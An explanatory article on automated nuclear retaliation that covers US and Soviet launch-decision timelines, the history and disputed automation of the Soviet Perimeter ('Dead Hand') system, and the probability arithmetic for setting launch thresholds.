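# Automated Nuclear Retaliation and the Yes-or-No Decision

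## How nuclear retaliation is decided and which parts can be automated

Nuclear retaliation is a state's use of nuclear weapons in response to a nuclear attack. The threat of retaliation is the core of nuclear deterrence, because a government that expects a devastating reply has a strong reason not to strike first. Since the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union (now Russia) have built satellites, radars, command posts and communication links that let them reply fast, possibly before the attacker's missiles land. Computers already do much of the work in these systems. Automated nuclear retaliation would also let a machine decide whether to retaliate. The machine would follow a decision rule, which specifies in advance what evidence leads to what action. The rule would have to turn uncertain evidence into a decision to launch or not to launch.

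As far as the public record shows, no state has handed the decision to retaliate wholly to a machine. Existing systems automate some steps and leave others to people, so most of the evidence on how a fully automatic system might behave is indirect.

### From detection to launch

The most detailed public timeline of a retaliation decision is for the United States. *Loose cannons* (Blair, 2020) describes what would happen if Russia fired land-based intercontinental missiles at the country. Bruce Blair was a missile launch officer in Montana in 1973 and later criticized the whole arrangement, but the sequence he describes is mostly procedure.

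| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines and send the data to warning centres |
| 4 | Warning teams report their confidence in a threat to North America: none, medium or high |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call advisers into a conference |
| 9–10 | A duty officer briefs the president on the threat and the response options |
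| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight; warning teams confirm the attack and update the predicted targets |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president picks an option and proves his or her identity with a code |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon war room sends the launch order |
| 20–22 | Crews check that the order is authentic and prepare the missiles |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
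| 27–30 | The first incoming warheads explode |

The president gets about six minutes of a missile's half-hour flight to decide, and may not have all the evidence for some of that time. The United States checks a warning with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, typically infrared satellites and radars. This practice is officially called "dual phenomenology" (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2025). But the radars first detect an intercontinental missile roughly ten minutes into its flight, according to Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons* (2025). The president's briefing therefore starts at about the same time as the radar check, and a president who decides early has only the satellite data.

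How the warning reaches the president is less certain than the table makes it look. Blair thought it might be a direct call to a mobile phone. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that the process is formal and moves up from junior staff to senior officials, with the president joining last. In a massive surprise attack, the commander would probably skip those steps. Knight-Boyle adds that officers are more likely to notify the president if the country is already in a crisis. This makes sense because the same signal is more likely to be a real attack when an attack was already plausible.

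A missile fired from a submarine takes 10 to 15 minutes to reach its target. In Blair's timeline, almost ten minutes pass before anyone briefs the president, and another five pass between the president's choice and the first missile leaving its silo, which leaves no time for deliberation. Staff could shorten some of these steps, but Blair concludes that a close-in submarine attack may make it impossible to launch before impact. Cruise missiles fired from coastal waters could arrive without warning.

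### Who gives the order

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and Knight-Boyle explains that the president needs nobody's agreement and has no legal duty to consult anyone. Advisers join the conference if staff can reach them in time, but by Blair's account they only listen unless the president asks for their views. Officers further down the chain of command check whether the order is genuine, not whether it is wise.

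The Soviet Union involved more people in the decision. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a book chapter that relies on a handful of unclassified accounts (Blair's earlier work among them), describes how the warning centre would send a "missile attack" signal to the General Staff, the military's central command. Terminals called Krokus would show senior officers the scale of the attack and where the warheads would probably fall. Another system, Kazbek, connected the supreme commander, who was the political leader, with the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. The supreme commander would decide based on their recommendations.

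That decision came in two stages. First, the preliminary command made launch physically possible and conditionally authorised it, without ordering it. The supreme commander could then give the launch order only if the warning system had produced a missile-attack signal, so the signal constrained the commander as well as warning of an attack. To strike first, the supreme commander and the defence minister would have had to order staff to generate the signal by hand.

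Russia today seems to have kept the shared arrangement. In *NC3 Decision Making*, Wellerstein (2019) reports the common belief that the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each carry a communications case and that at least two of them must agree. Outsiders do not know whether the president must be among those who agree. Most other nuclear states appear to leave the decision to a single leader.

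The usual argument for letting one person order nuclear retaliation is speed. Another is that if retaliation needs two people, an enemy can try to block it by killing either one. Wellerstein takes this second argument seriously but points out that a two-person rule could fall back to one person under conditions that planners set beforehand. Such a fallback would itself automate a small part of the decision through written procedure.

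### Before, during or after the explosions

A state can retaliate at three different moments, and the choice of moment determines how good its evidence can be.

Launch on warning means retaliating on sensor reports alone, before any warhead has exploded. Launch from under attack means retaliating after the first explosions, while the attack continues. Retaliation after ride-out means absorbing the whole attack and then retaliating with what survives. Waiting provides much better evidence, since a nuclear explosion on one's own territory is hard to confuse with a sensor fault, but it also risks losing the ability to retaliate. A decapitation strike, an attack meant to kill the leaders or cut their communications before they can order retaliation, might leave many missiles intact but no way to order their launch. Blair believed that American submarines could survive for weeks or months after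 a first strike, while the command network would probably collapse within minutes or hours.

The terms for when a launch happens are easy to confuse. American sources often write "launch under attack" when they mean launch on warning. General Lee Butler, a former commander of the US strategic forces whom Blair quotes, used the phrase for a launch before the first enemy warhead arrives. Russian has a separate term for each launch time, and English writers frequently translate the middle one, *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar*, as "launch on warning", although in stricter Soviet usage it meant a strike after the first warheads had landed.

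Moscow's past posture is hard to determine. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes launch on warning as a main Soviet option. In *Stabilizing Decisions*, Dvorkin (2015) treats it as a current concept on both sides and urges the two presidents to abandon it. Other specialists hold that the Soviet leadership would always have waited for explosions on Soviet soil before retaliating. What Russia would do today is unclear from public evidence.

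"Having" launch on warning can mean having the option or having a policy of using it, and Ford (2010), in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, separates the two. Late in the Cold War, the United States could reportedly fire some 90 percent of its Minuteman land-based missiles within three minutes of a valid order, yet neither it nor the Soviet Union had committed itself in doctrine to doing so on warning. Ford is right to make the distinction, but Butler complained that the option had in effect become the policy. On paper, the United States could accept a first wave of attacks, but in practice, he said, the military had built a process that pushed the president towards launching before it landed.

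### Four outcomes, two errors

Whenever the decision is made, it has four possible outcomes, depending on whether the attack is real and whether the president launches. *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (Winnefeld, 2019) describes them. James Winnefeld is a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning organisation.

| | The president launches | The president does not launch |
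|---|---|---|
| **The attack is real** | Retaliation, as planned | Missed attack |
| **There is no attack** | Launch on a false alarm | Close call |

A decision about nuclear retaliation can go wrong in two opposite ways. In a launch on a false alarm, the warning system reports an attack that is not happening, and the state starts a nuclear war while believing it is retaliating. In a missed attack, the warning system fails to report a real attack, or nobody acts on the report.

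With the same sensors and the same time, a state that demands less evidence before launching will miss fewer attacks but launch on more false alarms. The threshold is the level of evidence that separates "yes" from "no". Where to set it depends on how bad each error is and how likely an attack was before the signal arrived.

The grid leaves out one asymmetry. A launch on a false alarm cannot be undone, but a president who fails to launch on a real warning may still be able to retaliate later from submarines, provided that someone with authority survives and can reach them. How bad it is to miss a real attack therefore depends a good deal on how well the state has protected its command system, which is determined by engineering and budget decisions made years before any alarm.

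### Why there is no halfway launch

A decision structure is yes-no when it accepts only two answers and has a deadline after which silence counts as one of them. Under launch on warning, silence counts as no, because a president who has not decided by the time the warheads arrive can no longer launch before impact. Designers can also make yes the default. An early plan for Perimeter, a Soviet backup command system, would have treated the absence of a stop order as a yes, though its builders later rejected the idea.

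Warning teams rate their confidence that an attack is under way, and the evidence changes as radars refine the satellite data and the count of incoming missiles rises or falls. But someone who is 70 percent sure of an attack must still either launch a missile or not, and no country can recall a ballistic missile after launch.

A president who chooses a small strike over a large one is still deciding to launch, and if the alarm was false, even ten warheads landing on Russia would be an unprovoked nuclear attack. Bombers are closer to a real exception because their crews can turn back, although Winnefeld notes that they carry a small part of the American force and are rarely on alert. The Soviet preliminary command was designed to stop short of launch. Winnefeld proposes an order that would take effect a few hours after it is given. The president could cancel it if the alarm proved false, and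 the forces would carry it out if the president were dead.

Winnefeld blames part of the danger on the mindset that the only choices are immediate launch or nothing, and these examples partly support him. An order can be delayed or conditional, and a delay allows time for the evidence to improve. But when the delay ends, each missile is still either launched or not.

### Where a machine can act

A machine could report the attack, decide on the response, or carry out the order. People arguing about "AI in nuclear command" often don't distinguish between these tasks, and the public record is very different for each.

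Reporting is already heavily automated. Sensors and software detect missiles, and people interpret the output. For this reason, Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, calls the American early-warning systems semi-automated. The Soviet design apparently went further. If the indications of an attack exceeded a certain minimum, the signal might go straight to the top of the command system without an officer confirming it.

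Agahi describes newer software for this stage, a Northrop Grumman project under development in 2024 that uses machine learning to filter out false missile tracks by an object's speed, shape and altitude. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for AI that would merge satellite, radar and intelligence data on space and missile threats, preferably within two seconds. According to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026), the unit wants "confidence-scored alerts" that can feed human analysts or automated workflows. The request for bids is for a broad warning tool and gives software no authority over nuclear weapons, but a decision rule would need an input like a confidence score.

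Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, interviewed for War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, say that the Pentagon is giving nuclear operations lower priority as it adopts AI, with some progress in areas such as the cybersecurity of command systems. Outsiders cannot check much of this because, as Lin points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, it is not publicly known how any particular state uses AI for any particular task in nuclear command and control.

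Lin is firmer about who decides, saying that national leaders make the decision to use nuclear weapons in every known arrangement. Several governments have also pledged to keep it that way. But a decision can become automatic without a computer making it. From 1957 to 1968, the United States had standing orders, code-named Furtherance in the documents that Knight-Boyle cites, that included an "automatic" full nuclear response if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the country. The response would target both the Soviet Union and China, regardless of which had attacked. Officers would have carried out the orders, but the response had been chosen in advance. In October 1968, President Johnson's advisers unanimously urged him to revise the orders, and he did.

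Automation is easiest to overlook in carrying out the order. In the United States, people still pass the order along and launch the missiles, though Blair recalled practising so often that he and his crewmate could fire scores of missiles by reflex within a minute or two of receiving the order. He thought launch on warning turned people into "virtual automatons". In the Soviet system, a signal from Perimeter's command rockets could launch missiles from their silos with no action by the duty officers on the ground, although a person still had to order the launch of the command rockets.

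## The chain of conditions in the Soviet Perimeter system

Soviet designers built Perimeter to make retaliation possible after a decapitation strike. Its command rockets would launch only at the end of a chain of conditions, each of which a person or a device had to find true before the process could continue. Public accounts mostly agree on what the conditions were, but not on whether the last one involved a person. The name "Dead Hand" adds to the confusion because it sometimes means the whole system, officially called "Perimeter", and sometimes only an automatic trigger that would fire the rockets with nobody present.

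### The preliminary command

The chain began with the leaders, who had less time than their American counterparts. According to Podvig (2006), *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, the United States would in most scenarios have confirmation of an attack from both satellites and radars 20 to 25 minutes before the first impact. Moscow might detect nothing until about 20 minutes before impact, and its second type of sensor might confirm the attack only 15 to 17 minutes before, or even 10. Russia has less warning because American submarines can fire from close to its territory and because its radars stand near the targets they protect, so they pick up missiles late. In an interview published in Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet rocket forces, gave a similar figure for the Cold War, about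 14 minutes.

*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reports that Soviet planners considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it. They instead designed a procedure with two steps. If an alarm came in, the leaders could issue the preliminary command, which made a launch possible without ordering it. The General Staff would then wait for proof of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The leaders would decide whether to launch only after that proof arrived. Podvig, drawing on an interview with the Soviet defence official Gennady Khromov, thinks they might not have responded to a single missile or even a single explosion, assuming it was an accident.

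The same command also authorised at least one reserve command post to order the launch, provided the post could confirm nuclear explosions and establish that the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone. Perimeter was one of the systems that could carry such an order to the missiles.

### Gate by gate

Thompson (2009), in *Wired*, gave many English-speaking readers their first picture of Perimeter. One of his main sources was Valery Yarynich, a veteran of the Soviet rocket forces. In the passage reproduced in Isegoria's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), the system lies dormant until a high official switches it on, and then works through four if-then conditions. If it is on, it looks for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it finds them, it checks for a working link to the General Staff. If the link works, it shuts down. If the link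 is dead, it passes launch authority to a bunker, and the command rockets come after that.

The leadership had to order the system switched on. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, described a message from the General Staff that contained part of the codes for unlocking the missiles and let a radio station near Moscow act on its own. Without that message, nothing further down the chain could start a launch. When John Hines asked Korobushin whether an earthquake might set the system off, Korobushin replied that it was not on, and that it was for use only in a crisis. This safeguard fails if a surprise attack kills the leaders before they give the order. It may also protect less against false alarms than it seems to, because a crisis can last a long time. Vitalii Kataev, a Communist Party defence official who took part in the same interview, said that his department regarded the early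 1980s as a pre-war period. Neither man reported that anyone switched Perimeter on in those years, but Korobushin's condition could have allowed it to be on for much of that time.

With the system on, sensors had to register nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Thompson lists seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors; Korobushin listed light, radioactivity and overpressure. If they registered nothing, the chain stopped there, and the leaders could switch the system off once the alarm had passed. An earthquake might fool a seismic sensor, but it produces no nuclear flash or burst of radiation, so the risk of a false detection depends on whether one sensor was enough or several had to agree. Korobushin spoke of a combination. In Hines (1995), *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, the record of a 1993 interview with Kataev lists light, seismic shock, radiation "or" atmospheric density,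 which would mean any one of them was enough. Both records come from notes rather than tape, so the "or" may just be loose wording.

Whatever sensors the system used, an accidental explosion of a Soviet warhead could also trigger them, because it could produce the same light, shock and radiation as an attack. Andrian Danilevich, a senior General Staff officer, told Hines and colleagues that the command rockets would launch only after seismic activity indicated a massive hit. That condition would exclude a single accident if the designers set the seismic threshold high enough.

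The next condition was the loss of contact with the General Staff. If the line still worked, the answer was "no", and the decision about retaliation remained open. Thompson explained in his interview with KPBS that the system would then shut off, because people who could decide were still alive. But losing contact is only indirect evidence that the leaders are dead, since conventional bombing, sabotage or a broken relay could also cut the line. The line might also stay open when nobody with authority was left at the other end.

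The next link was the bunker crew, if there was one. According to Thompson's article, as quoted in *The Doomsday Machine* (2009), authority passed to whoever was on duty. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation summarised this as a single man with a launch button. Daily Kos (2009) carried what appears to be the account of David Hoffman, a journalist who published a book on the Soviet arms race that year. In it, three or four duty officers sit in a concrete globe deep underground near Moscow and work through a checklist. They check whether the switch is on, whether the lines to the Kremlin and the commanders are dead, and whether there is seismic and other evidence of nuclear strikes. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* places three officers under the Urals.

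The officers' role matters more than their number. In Hoffman's account, they could launch once all three answers were yes. This suggests that they could also refuse, which would have ended the process on this route. But they knew about the outside world only through the same sensors and lines. Podvig concludes that the crew's real freedom to decide is unknown.

Finally, the order had to reach the missiles. According to Blair, the radio station near Moscow sent it through a buried antenna to rocket sites as far as 600 miles away. The rockets then flew over the missile fields and broadcast the launch codes, for 20 to 50 minutes according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*. If a rocket failed, surviving missiles might still receive the order by another route. Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*, a blog post built on translated Russian news,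 places Perimeter inside a larger system called Link, which also had command rockets on trucks and command aircraft that trailed an eight-kilometre antenna. These backups made any order, genuine or mistaken, more likely to get through. The missiles could launch from their silos without their crews, so there was no later check to catch a mistake.

This last part of the chain is the best documented, because American intelligence watched a test of it. On 13 November 1984, by Blair's account, the General Staff sent the activating message from a simulated war room in Leningrad. The radio station then transmitted a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. In flight, the rocket relayed the order to a long-range missile in Kazakhstan, which launched from its silo toward a target area in Kamchatka. The exercise showed that a radio signal could fire a missile, but not who or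 what would decide in a war that the earlier conditions had been met, since there was no nuclear explosion and the General Staff was still alive.

### Did anyone have to press the button?

Blair wrote that a small team had to be present for certain mechanical steps and that the rest of the apparatus was automatic. Korobushin, however, told Hines in December 1992 that a system then in place would launch all the remaining missiles without anyone pushing a button, even if every leader and command centre was gone. According to Kataev, the centre could order the command rockets to be fired, or the leaders could remove a block and leave the launch to automatic triggers attached to each rocket.

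Korobushin had described the automatic trigger to Hines as a working system. Nine months after that interview, Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told Hines and colleagues that it was never built. Surikov said that he and his staff had designed the trigger, and that his institute's director and the party secretary for military industry had approved it. By his account, Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, who became chief of the General Staff in September 1984, then rejected it on the recommendation of Korobushin, an adviser he trusted.

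Danilevich's account is less clear. When Hines remarked that somebody had to push a button in the comparable American rocket system, Danilevich answered "Yes, that's right" and went on to talk about automatic transmission, which could refer to either country's system. Later in the conversation, he said more clearly that planners had considered a fully automatic system and rejected it because it could cause an accidental nuclear war.

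The best evidence against full automation of Perimeter is a 1985 document by Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee's military industry department. He complained that a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system had received too little attention. Under the proposal, the leaders would have activated the system in a crisis and notified the adversary. Podvig published the passage in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006). An official in Belyakov's position would hardly have made this complaint if the country already had such a system.

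| Account | What fires the command rockets | Fully automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson | Whoever is on duty in the bunker | Not part of the bunker procedure |
| Hoffman, as retold by Daily Kos | Three or four duty officers with a checklist | Planned, then dropped as too risky |
| Blair | Automatic devices, with a small team for mechanical steps | Largely in service |
| Korobushin, in Hines and colleagues | Sensors | In place, switched off outside a crisis |
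| Kataev, in Hines | An order from the centre, or sensors once leaders remove a block | Available |
| Surikov, in Hines and colleagues | Sensors, in his own design | Rejected and never built |
| Danilevich, in Hines and colleagues | Unclear | Rejected as dangerous |
| Podvig | A reserve command post | Discussed, never in operation |

Some of this conflict comes from confusing two kinds of automation. In a comment under his 2006 post, Podvig objected that Blair had mixed up launching a missile without its local crew, which the Soviet Union could do, with deciding to retaliate without human involvement. Kataev's statement that the system was operational by the early 1980s is similarly ambiguous, because Hines had asked him about the missiles, not the trigger.

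The eight witnesses are also less independent than they appear. Yarynich was a source for Thompson and, through his book, for much of what Podvig writes, and Kataev was present when Korobushin spoke. On balance, the evidence favours Podvig's account, at least up to 1985. There is less evidence for later years, and Korobushin was speaking in 1992.

According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, officials rejected the early plan, which treated silence as a yes, partly because there was a chance that nobody could stop the procedure once it was running.

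### How the chain let leaders postpone their answer

Thompson argued in the KPBS interview that the Soviet Union built Perimeter to restrain its own leaders. If radar showed something that could be an American strike or a flock of geese, leaders who expected to be dead in ten minutes would have a strong reason to launch immediately. With Perimeter on, they could wait, because the Soviet Union could still retaliate after explosions confirmed a strike, even if the leaders were dead. If the radar had detected geese, there would be no explosions and the system would stand down. Yarynich told Thompson that the system existed "to avoid a tragic mistake".

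The chain acts only if a real attack kills the leaders or cuts them off. That possibility makes waiting so dangerous for them. Because the chain covers it, they can start with an easier decision, whether retaliation should be possible if the alarm is real, before they know whether it is. Podvig notes that the threshold for the preliminary command was not very high because the command launched nothing. Yarynich also liked the effect on the leaders. "We remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military," he said, as quoted in Thompson, *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*.

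Waiting makes sense only if enough missiles survive. Podvig cites a Soviet document in which planners expected about 15 percent of their mobile launchers to survive an attack and still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Danilevich said that a tenth of the original arsenal would have been enough.

Others were less confident. Surikov told Hines that knowledgeable Soviet officials doubted their missiles and communications could survive an attack well enough to respond effectively, and preferred to strike first. Korobushin said he had mainly wanted a system that could launch as soon as it detected an attack, and that a decision took just 13 seconds to get from Moscow to all the launch sites. A leader who shared Surikov's doubts would have found little comfort in a chain that began only after the explosions. Perimeter allowed Soviet leaders to wait out an attack before responding, but it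 is much less certain that they would have done so.

Postponing the decision was also risky, because the preliminary command left fewer conditions to be met before a launch. Leaders who issued it at every doubtful alarm would have kept the forces in that state more of the time, relying on the sensors, the communication lines and the bunker crew.

### The arithmetic of joined conditions

A chain of conditions guards against false alarms because several errors must occur together to cause one. Suppose, hypothetically, that two sensors each report an attack by mistake once in 1,000 trials and detect 95 percent of real attacks. If their errors are independent, both raise a false alarm together with probability 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or once in 1,000,000 trials. Both detect a real attack with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so a rule that requires both will miss 9.75 percent of attacks.

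| Rule | False alarms | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| Both sensors must report an attack | 1 in 1,000,000 | 9.75% |
| Either sensor is enough | About 1 in 500 | 0.25% |

Requiring both sensors cuts false alarms by a factor of 1,000 and roughly doubles the missed attacks. That looks like an excellent bargain, but the million depends entirely on independence. Suppose that once in 10,000 trials a shared fault, such as a bad computer that processes both signals, makes both sensors report an attack. If *c* is the probability of the shared fault and *p* is each sensor's own error rate, the joint error is:

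*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*² = 0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.000101

That is about once in 9,900 trials, or roughly 100 times as often as before. The shared fault now causes nearly all of these joint errors, so halving each sensor's own error rate would lower the joint rate by less than one percent. Engineers would do far better to look for whatever the two sensors have in common.

A single event could falsely satisfy more than one of Perimeter's conditions. Suppose that, during a crisis, the explosion sensors have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm and the line to the General Staff has a 1 in 100 chance of failing. If the two failures were independent, the chance of both would be 1 in 100,000. But an accidental nuclear explosion near Moscow could both set off the sensors and cut the line. If half of the events that fool the sensors also break the line, the joint probability is 1 in 2,000, which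 is 50 times higher. The calculation should therefore use the chance that the line fails given that the sensors have reported an explosion, which can be far higher than the chance that it fails on an ordinary day.

The rule that kept Perimeter off outside a crisis has the same weakness. Having the system on for one percent of the time cuts the risk of an accident a hundredfold only if false signals are no more common in a crisis than in calm. Blair thought the risk clearly rose in a crisis, which is plausible because conventional fighting could damage sensors and communication lines.

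Long chains also fail more often when they are needed. Five conditions that each work 95 percent of the time in a real attack will all work only 77 percent of the time. This is a good reason to have several command posts and several kinds of transmitter, any one of which is enough.

### What this means for the American two-sensor rule

The American practice of checking satellite warnings against radar reduces the risk that a single fault will cause false alarms in both, because the two rely on different physics. Sunlight on high clouds, the usual explanation for the Soviet satellite alarm of 1983, would not appear on radar as a missile. Two satellites of the same design would offer much less protection, however good each one was.

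Satellite and radar sensors rely on different physics, but they can still share some causes of error because their data pass through the same computers and displays and are interpreted by the same people. Both can also correctly detect a launch that is not an attack. A satellite could detect the hot engine of a research rocket like the one that alarmed Russia in 1995, and radar could track the rocket itself, so agreement between them would prove only that something had been launched.

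Waiting for a second type of sensor to confirm an attack also takes time, and a president who decides before the radars report accepts the higher error rate of a single type. A strict rule will miss any attack that one of the sensors cannot detect. Soviet satellites, for example, could not cover every part of the ocean from which a submarine might fire. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, Soviet designers normally required radar to confirm a satellite alarm, but they also let the radars generate a "missile attack" signal alone, probably with stricter criteria and a longer tracking time.

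In a 2006 article, Podvig suggests that a false alarm is less likely in the American system than in the Russian one, but that the overall chance of a launch on a false alarm may be higher. The American system has such a good reputation that its operators might not question a false but credible warning, whereas Russian officers had watched their own system decay after 1991 and had reason to distrust it. Podvig gives no probabilities, which would be hard to estimate, but his reasoning is sound. Human doubt is one more condition in the chain, and it weakens as the sensors improve, so its probability can't be multiplied with the others as if it were independent.

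### Perimeter and Russian doctrine today

Perimeter probably still exists. Thompson said in 2009 that it was in place but not switched on, and that it mattered less to Russian strategy than it had to Soviet strategy. In November 2018 Viktor Yesin, a retired general, told a Russian weekly that the system was working and engineers had improved it. He added that it could launch only the few missiles that would survive a first strike.

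Russian Defense Policy also relays a rival account from Mikhail Timoshenko, a retired colonel. He wrote that Perimeter assessed the situation and made decisions independently, and that Russia took it off combat duty in June 1995 under an arms treaty with the United States. The blog puts a question mark after the part about the treaty. Yesin was chief of staff of the missile forces from 1994 to 1996, so he should have known about a removal in 1995, though Russia could have returned the system to duty later. Neither man's remarks establish whether a person still has to order the launch of the command rockets.

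Russia's published doctrine has moved closer to launch on warning and now includes two conditions for nuclear use that don't require an explosion first. The 2020 version, which Podvig quotes, reserves the right to use nuclear weapons on "receipt of reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles" attacking Russia or its allies. The 2024 version added reliable data on a massive launch of "air and space attack means", a much broader category than ballistic missiles.

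Podvig reads this as a clear sign that Russia could launch on warning data alone, but not as proof that it prefers to. The wording may be meant to make an attacker less certain of the outcome. He expects the basic procedure to be much the same, because the geography that led Soviet planners to wait for explosions has not changed. That seems the safer reading, since the doctrine permits Russia to use nuclear weapons under certain conditions but does not require it to. The doctrine also leaves "reliable" undefined, so an outsider cannot tell whether a satellite alarm would be enough or radar would have to confirm it.

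## Setting the parameters before the event

Russia's doctrine can leave the word "reliable" undefined because people will interpret it when an alarm comes. But a machine that applies a decision rule needs numerical parameters. Someone has to choose them, perhaps years before any attack, and the event that would test the choice has never happened.

### What someone has to choose

A rule for automatic retaliation would need at least five parameters. No state has published such a set, so the third column of this table is a guess based on who makes similar decisions now.

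| Parameter | Question | Who would probably set it | Evidence they would have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the attack | How many missiles count as an attack? | Political leaders, advised by war planners | Estimates of how few warheads could kill the leadership; records of accidents and research launches |
| Confidence | How likely must the attack be? | Political leaders | Sensor tests, plus a judgement about which error is worse |
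| Waiting time | How long may the system wait for better evidence? | War planners | Missile flight times and the time it takes to send an order |
| Lost contact | Which lines must be silent, and for how long? | The general staff and its communications engineers | Peacetime records of broken links |
| Targets | Whom does the reply hit? | Political leaders, choosing from planners' options | Whatever the sensors show about where the missiles came from |

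The waiting time is the easiest of these to reason about. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) assumes that the time staff need to explain a false alarm follows an exponential distribution. The share of false alarms still unexplained after *w* minutes is then e^(−*w*/*y*), where *y* is the average time to explain one. If *y* were two minutes (an invented figure), 5 percent of false alarms would still be unexplained after six minutes and only 0.25 percent after twelve. But the missiles' flight time limits the wait, and a warning that comes too late to act on is useless. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) counts an alert that misses its deadline as a false negative, like one that never comes.

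Contact can be lost for ordinary reasons in peacetime. In *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official history of the American Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, Ray describes how fishing trawlers cut undersea cables in the network that linked the northern radars to the command centre in Colorado. A rule that treated a silent line as evidence of an attack would have to allow for such breaks.

Targets are hard to set in advance because the rule may take effect before anyone knows who attacked. The Furtherance orders dealt with this by directing strikes on both the Soviet Union and China. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a study for the Pentagon by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, reports that exercises in the 1960s showed leaders would have to decide with a rough count of the warheads, their approximate impact times and areas, and perhaps a crude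 estimate of the country of origin. Under the decision handbook, they nevertheless had to choose whether to strike each communist country. Satellites have since improved the information, but a missile fired from a submarine is still harder to attribute than one fired from a known silo.

### Deriving the threshold

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, provides a mathematical basis for setting the confidence parameter. It deals with how to decide whether a noisy reading contains a real signal, and treats the trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks as a choice of where to set a cut-off.

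American warning officers work with this trade-off every day. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examines a 2011 US Strategic Command instruction that may since have been replaced. For each warning task, the instruction links performance to the rate of false reports. It calls this relationship "adjustable" but says false reports always remain possible. Theatre commanders, whose troops face short-range missiles that arrive quickly, want the fastest possible report and accept more false ones. For an attack on the United States itself, the instruction requires "unambiguous" warning.

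The theory explains why the two settings should differ. Let *p* be the probability that an attack is under way, given all the evidence. Let C_FA be the cost of launching on a false alarm and C_M the cost of not answering a real attack, each measured against what the right decision would have cost. Launching is an error only if there is no attack, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FA. Holding back is an error only if there is one, so its expected cost is *p* × C_M. Launching has the lower expected cost when

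*p* × C_M > (1 − *p*) × C_FA

which rearranges to

*p* > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M)

The right-hand side is the threshold. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a launch on a false alarm is nine times as bad as a missed attack, the threshold is 0.9, and if it is 999 times as bad, the threshold is 0.999. A false report in a theatre of war mostly sends soldiers to shelter unnecessarily, so C_FA is small and a low threshold makes sense.

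C_M covers only what a state loses by failing to retaliate in time. It excludes the damage from incoming warheads that will land whether or not the president launches, but includes any damage a launch would prevent by destroying weapons the enemy has not yet fired. C_M is smaller if submarines can still retaliate a week later, and someone who thinks retaliation has no value once deterrence has failed would set it near zero. The threshold then approaches 1, and the rule never launches. Two planners who agree about every sensor reading can therefore want very different thresholds, and testing the equipment will not settle their disagreement.

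The formula uses the probability of an attack, but a sensor doesn't measure that. Engineers can at best estimate how often a given signal appears during an attack and how often it appears without one. The ratio of those two rates is the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' theorem, multiplying it by the odds of an attack before the signal gives the odds after it. If π is the prior probability, the launch condition becomes

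P(signal | attack) / P(signal | no attack) > (C_FA / C_M) × (1 − π) / π

The left side describes the sensor, and the right side contains the harm from each kind of error and the prior probability of an attack. A planner who sets a cut-off for the signal has therefore assumed something about that probability, even if the planner never wrote the assumption down.

### The same alarm on two different days

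As an example with invented figures, suppose a sensor detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.01 percent of quiet periods. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is then 0.99 / 0.0001 = 9,900, which seems like overwhelming evidence of an attack.

Suppose the prior probability of an attack on a calm day is one in a million per period. In 100 million such periods there would be 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only 99 of roughly 10,100 alarms, or about 1 percent, would be real.

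Suppose that in a severe crisis the prior probability of an attack is one in a hundred. The same number of periods now contains a million attacks. The same sensor detects 990,000 of them and raises 9,900 false alarms, so about 99 percent of its alarms are real.

| Prior probability of attack | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 91% |
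| 1 in 100 | About 99% |

With a threshold of 0.9, the rule should launch in the crisis but not on the calm day. With a threshold of 0.999, it should not launch on either day. The signal is the same on both days, so a cut-off based only on the signal must launch on both or neither and cannot produce the result required at 0.9.

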